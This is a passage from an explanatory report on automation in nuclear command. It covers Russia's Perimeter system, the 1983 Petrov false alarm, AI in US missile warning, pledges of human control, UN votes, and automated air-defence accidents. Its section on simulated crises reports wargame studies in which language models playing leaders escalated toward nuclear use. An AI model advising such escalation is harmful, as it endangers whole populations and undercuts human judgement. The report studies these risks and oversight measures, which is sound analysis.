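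In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, told the same newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, who had run the main staff of those forces in the 1990s, said that it was working and that Russia had improved it. He was less confident that it could achieve much, because it could launch only the missiles that survived an enemy's first strike, and he expected few to survive. He was also arguing that Russia should consider striking first if the United States put missiles in Europe, so he had a reason to play down retaliation.

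Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand on social media in the summer of 2025, during a quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move. The exchange showed that the name still works as a threat, but it gave no information about the system itself.

Some Russian media reports claim that Perimeter now uses a form of AI, according to Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*. This could mean anything from better filtering of sensor data to a computer that authorises a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, treat the Soviet system as a set of hand-written rules that delegated authority to a lower-level official. Karakayev and Yesin confirmed that Perimeter exists, but neither publicly settled who or what gives the final order. (Russia's current statements on human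 control belong with the other nuclear powers' pledges.)

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm came from the satellites that watched for American launches, not from Perimeter. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, they signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow that received the data. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

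Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real and report up the chain of command. He could not launch anything. In Timoshenko's description of Soviet procedure, a duty officer at the warning centre must first decide whether he is looking at a malfunction or a war. If he raises the alarm, it goes to a duty general at the General Staff, who alerts the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Petrov said in later interviews that the rules required him to rely on the computer's data, and that he reported the alarm as false even though he put the odds of being right at about even.

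He gave several reasons for his doubt. An American first strike would presumably involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Colleagues who checked the satellites' images could not see any missiles, and ground radars later found none. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as rocket flames.

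Accounts differ on how much depended on him. Many retellings say he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. The Russian government said in 2006 that no one person could have started or prevented one, because retaliation required confirmation from several sources. Korobushin's interview with Hines supports this. He said that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that commanders did not consider it confirmed until radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. There were no missiles for the radars to track on 26 September.

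Under that rule, Soviet leaders would have spent about 16 minutes with a satellite warning they could not confirm. They already feared an attack. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it his agency's "main objective" not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 Andropov led the country. Katayev recalled that his department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Blair thought that leaders who heard that an attack was under way might well have retaliated.

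Petrov was probably not the only safeguard against the false alarm starting a war, but he spared nervous leaders about 15 minutes of waiting for the radars, during which someone might have decided not to wait. After the radars' deadline, the leaders would have had little time to think. Korobushin said that the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and that the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. Out of 14 minutes, that leaves less than 13 to decide.

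Klare concludes that machines are not capable of doubts like Petrov's. This is true of the machine Petrov was watching, but it's too strong as a general claim. A programmer could have written a rule that treated an attack by five missiles as suspicious, or one that waited for radar to confirm the attack. But somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand, whereas Petrov could use what he knew about American strategy and the faults of a new system.

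Perimeter as Yarynich described it would not have launched anything that night, even if it had been switched on, because no weapon had exploded and the General Staff was still answering. Requiring an explosion, rather than only a warning, is central to the case for the system.

### The case for automatic retaliation

Supporters of such a system argue that it deters a first strike, because killing the leadership achieves little if retaliation follows anyway. A second argument is that it protects against hasty decisions by a country's own leaders. Yarynich argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, and retaliation would follow a real attack even if the leader died.

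The second argument can be put in numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that a warning is real and $r$ the chance that retaliation will still happen if the leader waits and the attack is real. Let $V$ be the value the leader places on retaliating and $W$ the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake. A leader who thinks only in these terms will launch at once if

$$p(1-r)V > (1-p)W, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{W}{W+(1-r)V}.$$

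Suppose the leader gives $V$ and $W$ equal weight. If the ability to retaliate has only a 10 percent chance of surviving the attack, the leader launches when the warning seems more than about 53 percent likely to be real. If a backup raises that chance to 95 percent, the threshold rises to about 95 percent. The backup makes waiting less risky whether a computer or officers in a bunker take the last step.

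The calculation leaves out the chance that the backup launches by mistake. Perimeter makes accidental war less likely only if the hasty launches it prevents outnumber the false launches it causes, and nobody outside Russia has the data to compare the two.

Soviet secrecy also fits the argument that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders better than the argument that it was meant to deter an enemy. A system can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it, but it would calm Soviet leaders just as well in secret. The Soviet military did not even tell its own arms negotiators about Perimeter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet negotiator at the time: "I was never told about Perimeter." Ordinary military secrecy could also explain the silence.

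In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider building its own dead hand. They argued that faster weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. Klare quotes them as saying that the country might therefore need an AI system, with "predetermined response decisions", that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces".

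This resembles Perimeter less than the name suggests. On Yarynich's account, Perimeter waits until explosions have occurred and headquarters has gone silent. A system designed to save time might have to act before the warheads landed, and would then depend on the kind of warning data that was wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea at a conference that September with the words "No. We do not," although he favoured AI in most military work.

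Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control with Russia, makes a different objection in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026). He says the United States has already planned for an attack that kills its leaders, so automation would add much risk for little benefit. He thinks Russia might judge this differently because its leaders trust their forces less to carry out an order. Perimeter's design partly supports this, since it bypasses the missile crews, but the version Yarynich described still relies on a few officers in the bunker. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, the United States dealt with the same problem by authorising some commanders in advance to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions.

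### False triggers, hacking and irreversibility

Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set off the system. Korobushin replied that it was switched off. This is reassuring in peacetime, but it leaves open whether an earthquake could set off the system in a crisis, when it would be on.

Requiring both an explosion and a broken link protects against a false alarm from an earthquake that leaves the lines intact. As with the American warning sensors, it protects less well against a single cause that affects both. One nuclear explosion near a command centre, whether from an accident, a terrorist bomb or a limited strike, could register on the sensors and cut the lines. Fighting or sabotage could also break the lines during the same crisis that led someone to switch the system on.

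A hacker could cause such a failure deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an outsider might try to start a war between two enemies this way, or disable a country's ability to retaliate. They think machine learning would add to the danger because people might not understand how the system reached its decisions. Hand-written rules like Perimeter's are easier to inspect, but inspecting them doesn't help if an intruder feeds the system false data.

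However, they worry most that automation could make nuclear threats more useful. They surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that humans controlled the threatened launch. Others read that a computer would attack automatically once sensors detected an intervention.

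Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and it made the politicians 9 points more likely to support backing down. But the politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, so it isn't clear why automation made them more likely to support backing down. Respondents were also told that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies that it wasn't bluffing.

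These results apply only partly to Perimeter. The imaginary Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons first, which would be so dangerous for Russia that people might doubt it would follow through. A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack has much less reason to hold back. An enemy might instead doubt that anyone would be left to give the order, and a country can reduce that doubt by protecting its commanders and missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend forces that can survive a first strike, because they give a government less reason to automate.

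Automatic retaliation is also very hard to stop. Korobushin described a system that would launch every remaining missile, so even a small attack that happened to kill the leadership could bring the largest possible response. A leader who had switched the system on could presumably switch it off while alive and in contact, but it is built for when no such leader exists. Yarynich said the officers in the bunker could still refuse to launch, while Korobushin described a system in which nobody could.

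## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and the pledges of human control

The dispute about Perimeter is over the last step before a launch, while most of the dispute about artificial intelligence is over earlier steps: identifying what the sensors have detected, judging whether it is an attack, and choosing which options to present to a leader. Nearly all the public information about this use of artificial intelligence comes from the United States.

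### What is in use and what is only planned

Experts disagree about whether nuclear command uses AI at all, largely because they mean different things by the term. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. They count the rule-based programs that pick out a missile launch from sensor data, work out its trajectory and pass the result to human operators. In the same month, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. (This is the general who rejected an American dead hand in 2019.)

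He probably had newer software in mind, but his claim is hard to reconcile with what US Strategic Command, which directs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025. Mishra and Reiner quote the command as seeing opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture".

| Tool | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Rule-based programs that detect launches and calculate trajectories | In use |
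| Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD | In use |
| AI models of how warheads age | In use, outside NC3 |
| AI to protect NC3 from hackers | Work under way |
| Machine learning to reduce false missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
| Software to fuse satellite, radar and intelligence data on missile threats | Pentagon asked for proposals in September 2026 |
| AI to spot faulty warning sensors | Proposed |
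| AI to help commanders plan and choose during a crisis | A stated aim, with few public details |

Pathfinder is the closest thing to modern AI in the live warning system. It draws on military, commercial and government sensors whose data used to be kept in separate systems. NORAD says it lets operators assess threats faster.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software meant to counter false tracks, which Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile.

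The Pentagon has since asked for something much more ambitious. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a call for proposals due on 24 September, describes software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports. It would have to produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two, and attach a confidence score to each alert. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the project with missile defence in wartime, when operators must quickly decide where to use scarce interceptors. Agahi treats it as relevant to nuclear warning too, which seems reasonable, since a satellite that detects a missile launch is useful for both.

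The call leaves open how much authority the software would have. Its requirements include alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows" and a direct connection to other machines to drive automated command and control. Contractors could therefore meet the requirements with a system that only advises people, and the military could later use it to trigger actions without human involvement.

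Some companies also sell software that tries to predict military action. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* connects this with "left of launch", the military's term for stopping an enemy's missiles before they take off, by hacking, sabotage or bombing. One contractor, Rhombus Power, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 were accurate. That 78 percent accuracy is of little use in judging the software for nuclear warning, because it doesn't show how often the software predicted an attack that never came. Rhombus says its analysis helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear escalation. A wrong prediction could lead a government to bomb missiles that nobody was about to fire.

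Analysts also disagree about how fast AI is entering nuclear command. Mishra and Reiner think it is speeding up, because the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI and by 2025 Strategic Command was explicitly asking for it. But Scharre and Depp (2026), who study AI and nuclear stability, judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat". They said that work on NC3 cybersecurity continues, but that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it for some of these in the war with Iran.

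Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, published *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which sounds more urgent. It describes AI as already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear forces and the systems around them. Scharre and Depp are probably the better guide to NC3 itself, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative has a good point about the surrounding systems, because an analyst who uses AI to write an intelligence report can influence a president's advisers even if no one installs AI in NC3.

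### Fewer false alarms and more time

The failures of 1979 and 1980 are a good argument for better software. Agahi suggests that AI could monitor sensor readings for unusual patterns and alert operators to a malfunction. A program trained on NORAD's normal messages might have flagged the random 2s from the faulty chip at once. But NORAD dealt with that fault by adding an ordinary check for altered messages, so not every such problem needs machine learning.

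Agahi also mentions comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. American satellites were already doing this in 1980. AI might make the comparison more accurate, but it would not add a new source of evidence.

The invented figures used earlier for American warning sensors show roughly what a better filter could achieve. There, the chance of an attack in a given hour was 1 in 10 million, and a sensor system that detected 99 percent of attacks gave a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000. Suppose AI removes 90 percent of the false alarms and misses no additional attacks. The chance that an alarm is real becomes

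$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) \approx \frac{10^{-7} \times 0.99}{10^{-7} \times 0.99 + 10^{-5}} \approx 0.01$$

An alarm is now about ten times as likely to be real, but 99 out of 100 alarms are still false, so the officers would still need a second source.

The officers' experience changes more. A false alarm would come about once every 11 years instead of once every 14 months, so most officers would never have dealt with one and might find their first very convincing. They would have to learn from drills the scepticism that officers used to learn on the job, though this is no reason to keep a bad filter.

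A stricter filter may also miss more real launches, especially if a missile behaves differently from those in the filter's training data. Governments fear this error at least as much as false alarms. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push countries to automate more.

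AI could also save time. In the earlier illustration of an American launch under attack, the steps other than the president's decision took 20 minutes, including 6 to assess the warning. That left the president 10 minutes to decide before a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. If AI cut the assessment to 2 minutes, the president would have 14. But the president would still have no time to decide if a missile from a submarine arrived in 15 minutes, because the other steps would take 16.

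Supporters of AI in warning systems assume that the president would get to use the minutes it saves. That depends on the plans and on the adversary. If both sides speed up, each may feel it has to decide sooner, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that people might then have to rely on AI to keep up.

### False confidence before the decision

Shanahan thinks automated launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit. He is more worried that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, possibly without their knowing that AI had any part in it.

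One program might mistake a harmless object for a missile. A second program, which summarises intelligence, might use that result to interpret troop movements as preparation for war, and a third might then draft a briefing that describes an attack as highly likely. The president's advisers could think that three analyses agreed, when all three depended on one mistake. Shanahan calls such chains of error cascading effects, and he expects automation bias to make them worse, because people in a crisis are short of time and under great stress.

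Confidence scores could add to the problem. A score of 99 percent might mean that the software is almost sure an object is a missile, but a tired officer could easily take it to mean that an attack is almost certain. The missiles that caused the alarm of March 1980 were real, but the Soviet Union had fired them for training. Agahi similarly notes that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

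The training data differ in the same way. Countries often test missiles and launch satellites, so engineers have many examples from which software can learn to recognise a rocket. But as Su and colleagues point out, there have been few nuclear crises from which it could learn what a government intends or how a leader should respond.

Combining all the data in one program could also weaken the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers had direct lines to the sensors. If every command post gets its data from the same fusion software, an error in that software will look the same on every screen. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from, which would help officers who had time to read it. Keeping some direct lines outside the software would be safer.

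*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that hackers could corrupt an AI system's training data or tamper with its code, and that large AI models are opaque enough for this to go unnoticed. Shanahan adds that an adversary could use fake audio or video of a leader to invent a threat. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options.

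The Federation also says in its memo that automation bias can move a person from being in the loop to being on it. That is not quite right by the definitions used here, since a president who approves without thinking is still in the loop. But keeping him in the loop does not improve the information he acts on.

Shanahan worries that AI could help an adversary find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. This danger would remain even if the country kept AI out of its own command system entirely. A government that could no longer count on these weapons would have more reason to fire on warning of an attack, and Su and colleagues think some governments might adopt that policy.

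### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to study what advice large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, would give in a crisis. The model plays a leader or an adviser in an imaginary conflict and chooses what to do. A well-known early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and co-workers. Su and colleagues report that multiple studies and wargames have found that language models could speed up decisions and contribute to escalation or even nuclear use.

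These results are a good reason not to let a language model act for a government. They are weaker evidence about the advice that a president would receive. The games differ from a real crisis in several ways:

- A model that plays a leader makes the decision itself, while a real adviser would have to persuade people who can question or ignore it.
- The experimenter writes the list of possible actions. If a nuclear strike is one of a dozen choices on a menu, a model may choose it more often than it would suggest one unprompted.
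- The model may treat the crisis as fiction. It has learned from novels and films as well as from history, and a story in which everyone calms down is less exciting.
- Companies replace their models every few months, so a result from 2024 may not apply to a model from 2026.

None of this shows that the models would be safer in reality, because a model that plays cautiously in a game could still give reckless advice when the facts are confusing. A more useful experiment would give the same simulated crisis to two groups of experienced officers, one with a model's advice and one without, and compare their decisions. The comparison would also measure automation bias, which a game between models cannot.

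### What the pledges cover

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising human control. The Arms Control Association has collected statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states and calls the result a "broad but loose consensus". The table also shows which of the six steps, from sensing to stopping, each promise seems to cover.

| Country and date | Promise | Steps covered |
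| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Assessing, choosing, authorising, carrying out |
| United States, October 2022 | A human in the loop for the same critical actions | The same |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The same, but perhaps not every critical action |
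| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever the use of AI | Authorising; others unclear |
| China, November 2024, with the United States | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Choosing, authorising |
| China, November 2025 | Humans "take the ultimate responsibility", and control all relevant weapons | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |
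| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Choosing, authorising |
| Pakistan, undated | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Choosing, authorising |

The Association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

The pledges differ mainly in whether they cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons or also everything critical to informing and executing it. Suppose that software detects missiles, classifies them as an attack, cuts the list of responses to two and drafts an order for each, and the president then picks one. This would satisfy a pledge of human control over the decision, but it would break the wider pledge because no person helped assess the attack or narrow the options.

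The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have all endorsed the wider wording, most recently in a document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. But how much it requires depends on what counts as "critical". In November 1979, NORAD's computers automatically sent a false warning of a mass attack to other command posts. If sending such a warning is critical to informing the president, a state whose computers still do this automatically is breaking the pledge. If it isn't, it's hard to see why an AI program's assessment of the same data would be. Su and colleagues find that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

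The American wording has also changed. Strategic Command repeated the full promise in 2025, including "all actions critical to". The national report of May 2026 omits those words but adds that the promise applies "in all cases". The Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation, and the omission may have been meant only to shorten the sentence. But an official who wanted to automate more could argue that one person somewhere in the process is now enough.

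Congress used narrower language in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. Positive human actions are things a person must do, such as turning a launch switch. The principle covers the steps crews take to carry out the president's decision, but not the warnings and advice that come before it. The section is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", so it is weaker than a ban.

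Some of the best-known texts also cover less than people may assume. According to Shanahan, the 2022 paper by the three Western powers does not mention AI. This omission matters little, because a promise of human involvement rules out older automation as well as AI. Shanahan also points out that a draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI contained the wider nuclear promise, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

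The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrow and non-binding, but it was the first time China had publicly agreed with the United States on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call it a "valuable first step". Shanahan agrees that it was a beginning, and his only doubt is whether later governments will follow through.

Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Russia's own promise that human judgement plays a "decisive role". Russia does at least mention strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders.

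### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The resolution calls for "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated worldwide.

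Six of the nine votes against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The first four had already promised human control in some form. Their votes may still be consistent with those promises, because the resolution covers whole command systems and most of the pledges cover less. Its opening lines also call the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that wants to keep its weapons could reject that claim and still mean what it said about human control.

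A second vote on the same day supports this reading for Britain and France, which were not among the five countries that opposed a more general resolution on military AI. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against both resolutions, which suggests they had broader objections to the UN taking up military AI.

The United States, Russia and France each mentioned human control in their national reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The promises therefore remain separate national statements. In July the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to carry out or enforce them.

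India, which is outside the treaty, returned to the subject at the UN on 19 October. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), its delegate said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This promise still covered only that decision.

### Fail-safe reviews and the problem of proof

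A government can examine its own systems without an international agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. It argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before anyone relies on it.

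The reviewers would need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. As a partial remedy, the Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency to the council that oversees the American nuclear arsenal.

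The memo also describes a good test. Evaluators would measure how often a model's output is confident but false, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would have specialists attack the system as a hostile government might. They would also watch real operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. This last test is particularly important because operators who catch errors in calm conditions may miss them during an alarm.

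The Defense Innovation Unit wants its system to update its models of weapons' performance continuously, so between periodic reviews the officers on duty could be using a version that reviewers have not approved. A sensible rule would require new tests after any significant change and let operators return quickly to the last version that passed.

Even an excellent review would not prove anything to other countries. Inspectors can count missile silos from space but cannot see whether a person or a program assesses a warning inside a command post. Showing them the software would reveal secrets and perhaps weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. It would also settle little, because the same software might wait for a person's approval on one setting and act by itself on another, and an operator could change the setting after the inspectors left. About four decades after Perimeter entered service,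 outsiders still cannot confirm who or what takes its final step.

As a smaller first step than verification, Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states tell one another which uses of AI they find most destabilising and agree on standards for safety and testing. They could begin with a list of the actions each country considers critical. This would turn a vague promise into a specific one that a country's own officers and legislators could check, though it would not stop anyone from lying.

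## Weapons that can fire without a further human order

Most nuclear-armed states promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but navies have let computers fire some conventional weapons since about 1980. They originally did this because a gun defending a ship against a missile may have only a few seconds to hit it.

### Defence against missiles

Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, is the last defence on many US Navy ships. It can hit a missile about 1.5 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 5 seconds. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used Phalanx to shoot down a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship, according to American officials. A person who first noticed the missile at that range would not have had time to identify it and fire.

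Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles with a much longer range. Patriot is a land-based system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. All three have modes in which a person must order each shot and a mode in which the computer fires by itself.

| System | What the crew sets beforehand | What happens in automatic mode | What the crew can still stop |
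| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx | The mode, and which speeds and courses count as a threat | The gun searches, tracks, fires and checks for a hit | Further firing, if someone reacts within seconds |
| Aegis | The mode, and rules about a target's speed, height, course and identity | The ship fires at any target that fits the rules | A launch, by an order or by a key that disables the weapons |
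| Patriot | The mode, the criteria for classifying targets, and the readiness of the launchers | The battery fires at targets that its computer classifies as threats | A launch, if the crew spots the error first |

Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes the Aegis rules in the most detail. Officers write the rules for the ship's mission and surroundings, and can keep the fully automatic ones switched off until they expect a heavy attack. When they switch these on, they delegate the decision to fire in advance, but the crew remains "on the loop", able to supervise and intervene. Human supervision of Phalanx is weaker. An operator who knows that a friendly helicopter is coming can switch the gun to manual, but five seconds is not enough time to correct a mistake she did not expect.

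Phalanx also cannot tell friend from foe. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* launched a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The strips presumably met the gun's criteria for a threat, which did not include whether another ship was in the line of fire.

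Errors like this are tolerable at sea, where there are few bystanders and the ship might otherwise be lost. They are more harmful when the weapon has a longer range and many friendly aircraft are in the air.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, so they fired, believing they were defending themselves. The missile killed the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

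This was not a case of a computer firing on its own. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found several causes:

- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world and not just the threat from Iraq.
- The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, but not to identify false alarms.
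- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic.

The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But it is hard to ask people to wait when they believe a missile will hit them within a minute, unless they have a reason to doubt the computer's classification. One good reason was that anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and the Iraqi air force did not fly during the invasion. A crew trained for the conditions of that war might have used this fact to doubt the classification, much as Petrov doubted his warning because it showed so few missiles.

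The second shootdown was more automatic. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 fighter near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Scharre's account, the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. The battery's computer was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer at headquarters ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the battery fired as soon as they were ready. White's aircraft happened to be where the missiles began searching for a target.

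Everyone involved may have thought that a person still had to order the shot. The standby setting had served as the approval step, and an order given for another reason took the system off standby. A rule that a human must be in the loop gives little protection if the people involved don't know which of their actions allows the weapon to fire.

A January 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked badly, that its batteries lacked information from other sensors, and that its operating procedures were too automatic for the war in Iraq. The Army had designed those procedures for heavy missile attacks and trained the crews to trust the software. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

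With so few missiles and so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate would make many of the warnings false. If Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only 1 friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles, and nearly half of its missile warnings would have been wrong. This error rate is invented, and many of the flights never came near a battery. In a war with hundreds of enemy missiles and few friendly planes, a much smaller share of the same software's warnings would be false.

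John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years and studied the human side of these accidents for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed the Army for automating whatever it could without asking what would be left for the crew to do, which he called undisciplined automation. He also blamed it for then training crews in fixed drills, as if supervising a computer were easier than operating a weapon by hand. Hawley thinks it is harder, because the supervisor has to understand both the air battle and how the software goes wrong. He pointed out that Patriot had already misclassified aircraft in tests before the war.

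He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". This fits the Tornado case well, because the crew had the authority to refuse but lacked the knowledge that would have led them to do so. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because either better training or a control panel that made it obvious what "ready" would do might have prevented the misunderstanding.

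The Defense Science Board recommended more control by the operators, and changes to the software, displays and training to support it. Against ballistic missiles, a crew that stops to check may lose the chance to intercept. That risk is much smaller against aircraft, which are slower, and aircraft are also far more often friendly. A sensible compromise is to let the computer fire at ballistic missiles during a known attack and to require an order for everything else. But this relies on the target's classification, which was wrong in both accidents.

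### USS Vincennes, 1988

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 they were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio, but it did not respond. Captain Will Rogers authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board about seven minutes after take-off.

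The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner was in its assigned air corridor, was transmitting a civilian code and had been climbing since takeoff. Yet sailors in the ship's control room told Rogers that it was descending towards them and gaining speed.

An operator's early error probably shaped what followed. He reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s, but the investigators thought his equipment had picked it up from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left the equipment pointed there while the airliner flew on. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted later information to fit, which the investigators blamed on stress and unconscious distortion of the data.

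The design of Aegis also contributed. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it off a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Some later researchers think part of the confusion came from track numbers, the labels Aegis gives to aircraft. The airliner's original number had passed to another plane that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct information about that plane instead of the airliner.

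Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, more than three times as long as the Patriot crew had. The correct information was on the ship throughout. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat, but unlike Rogers, he wasn't in a gunfight.

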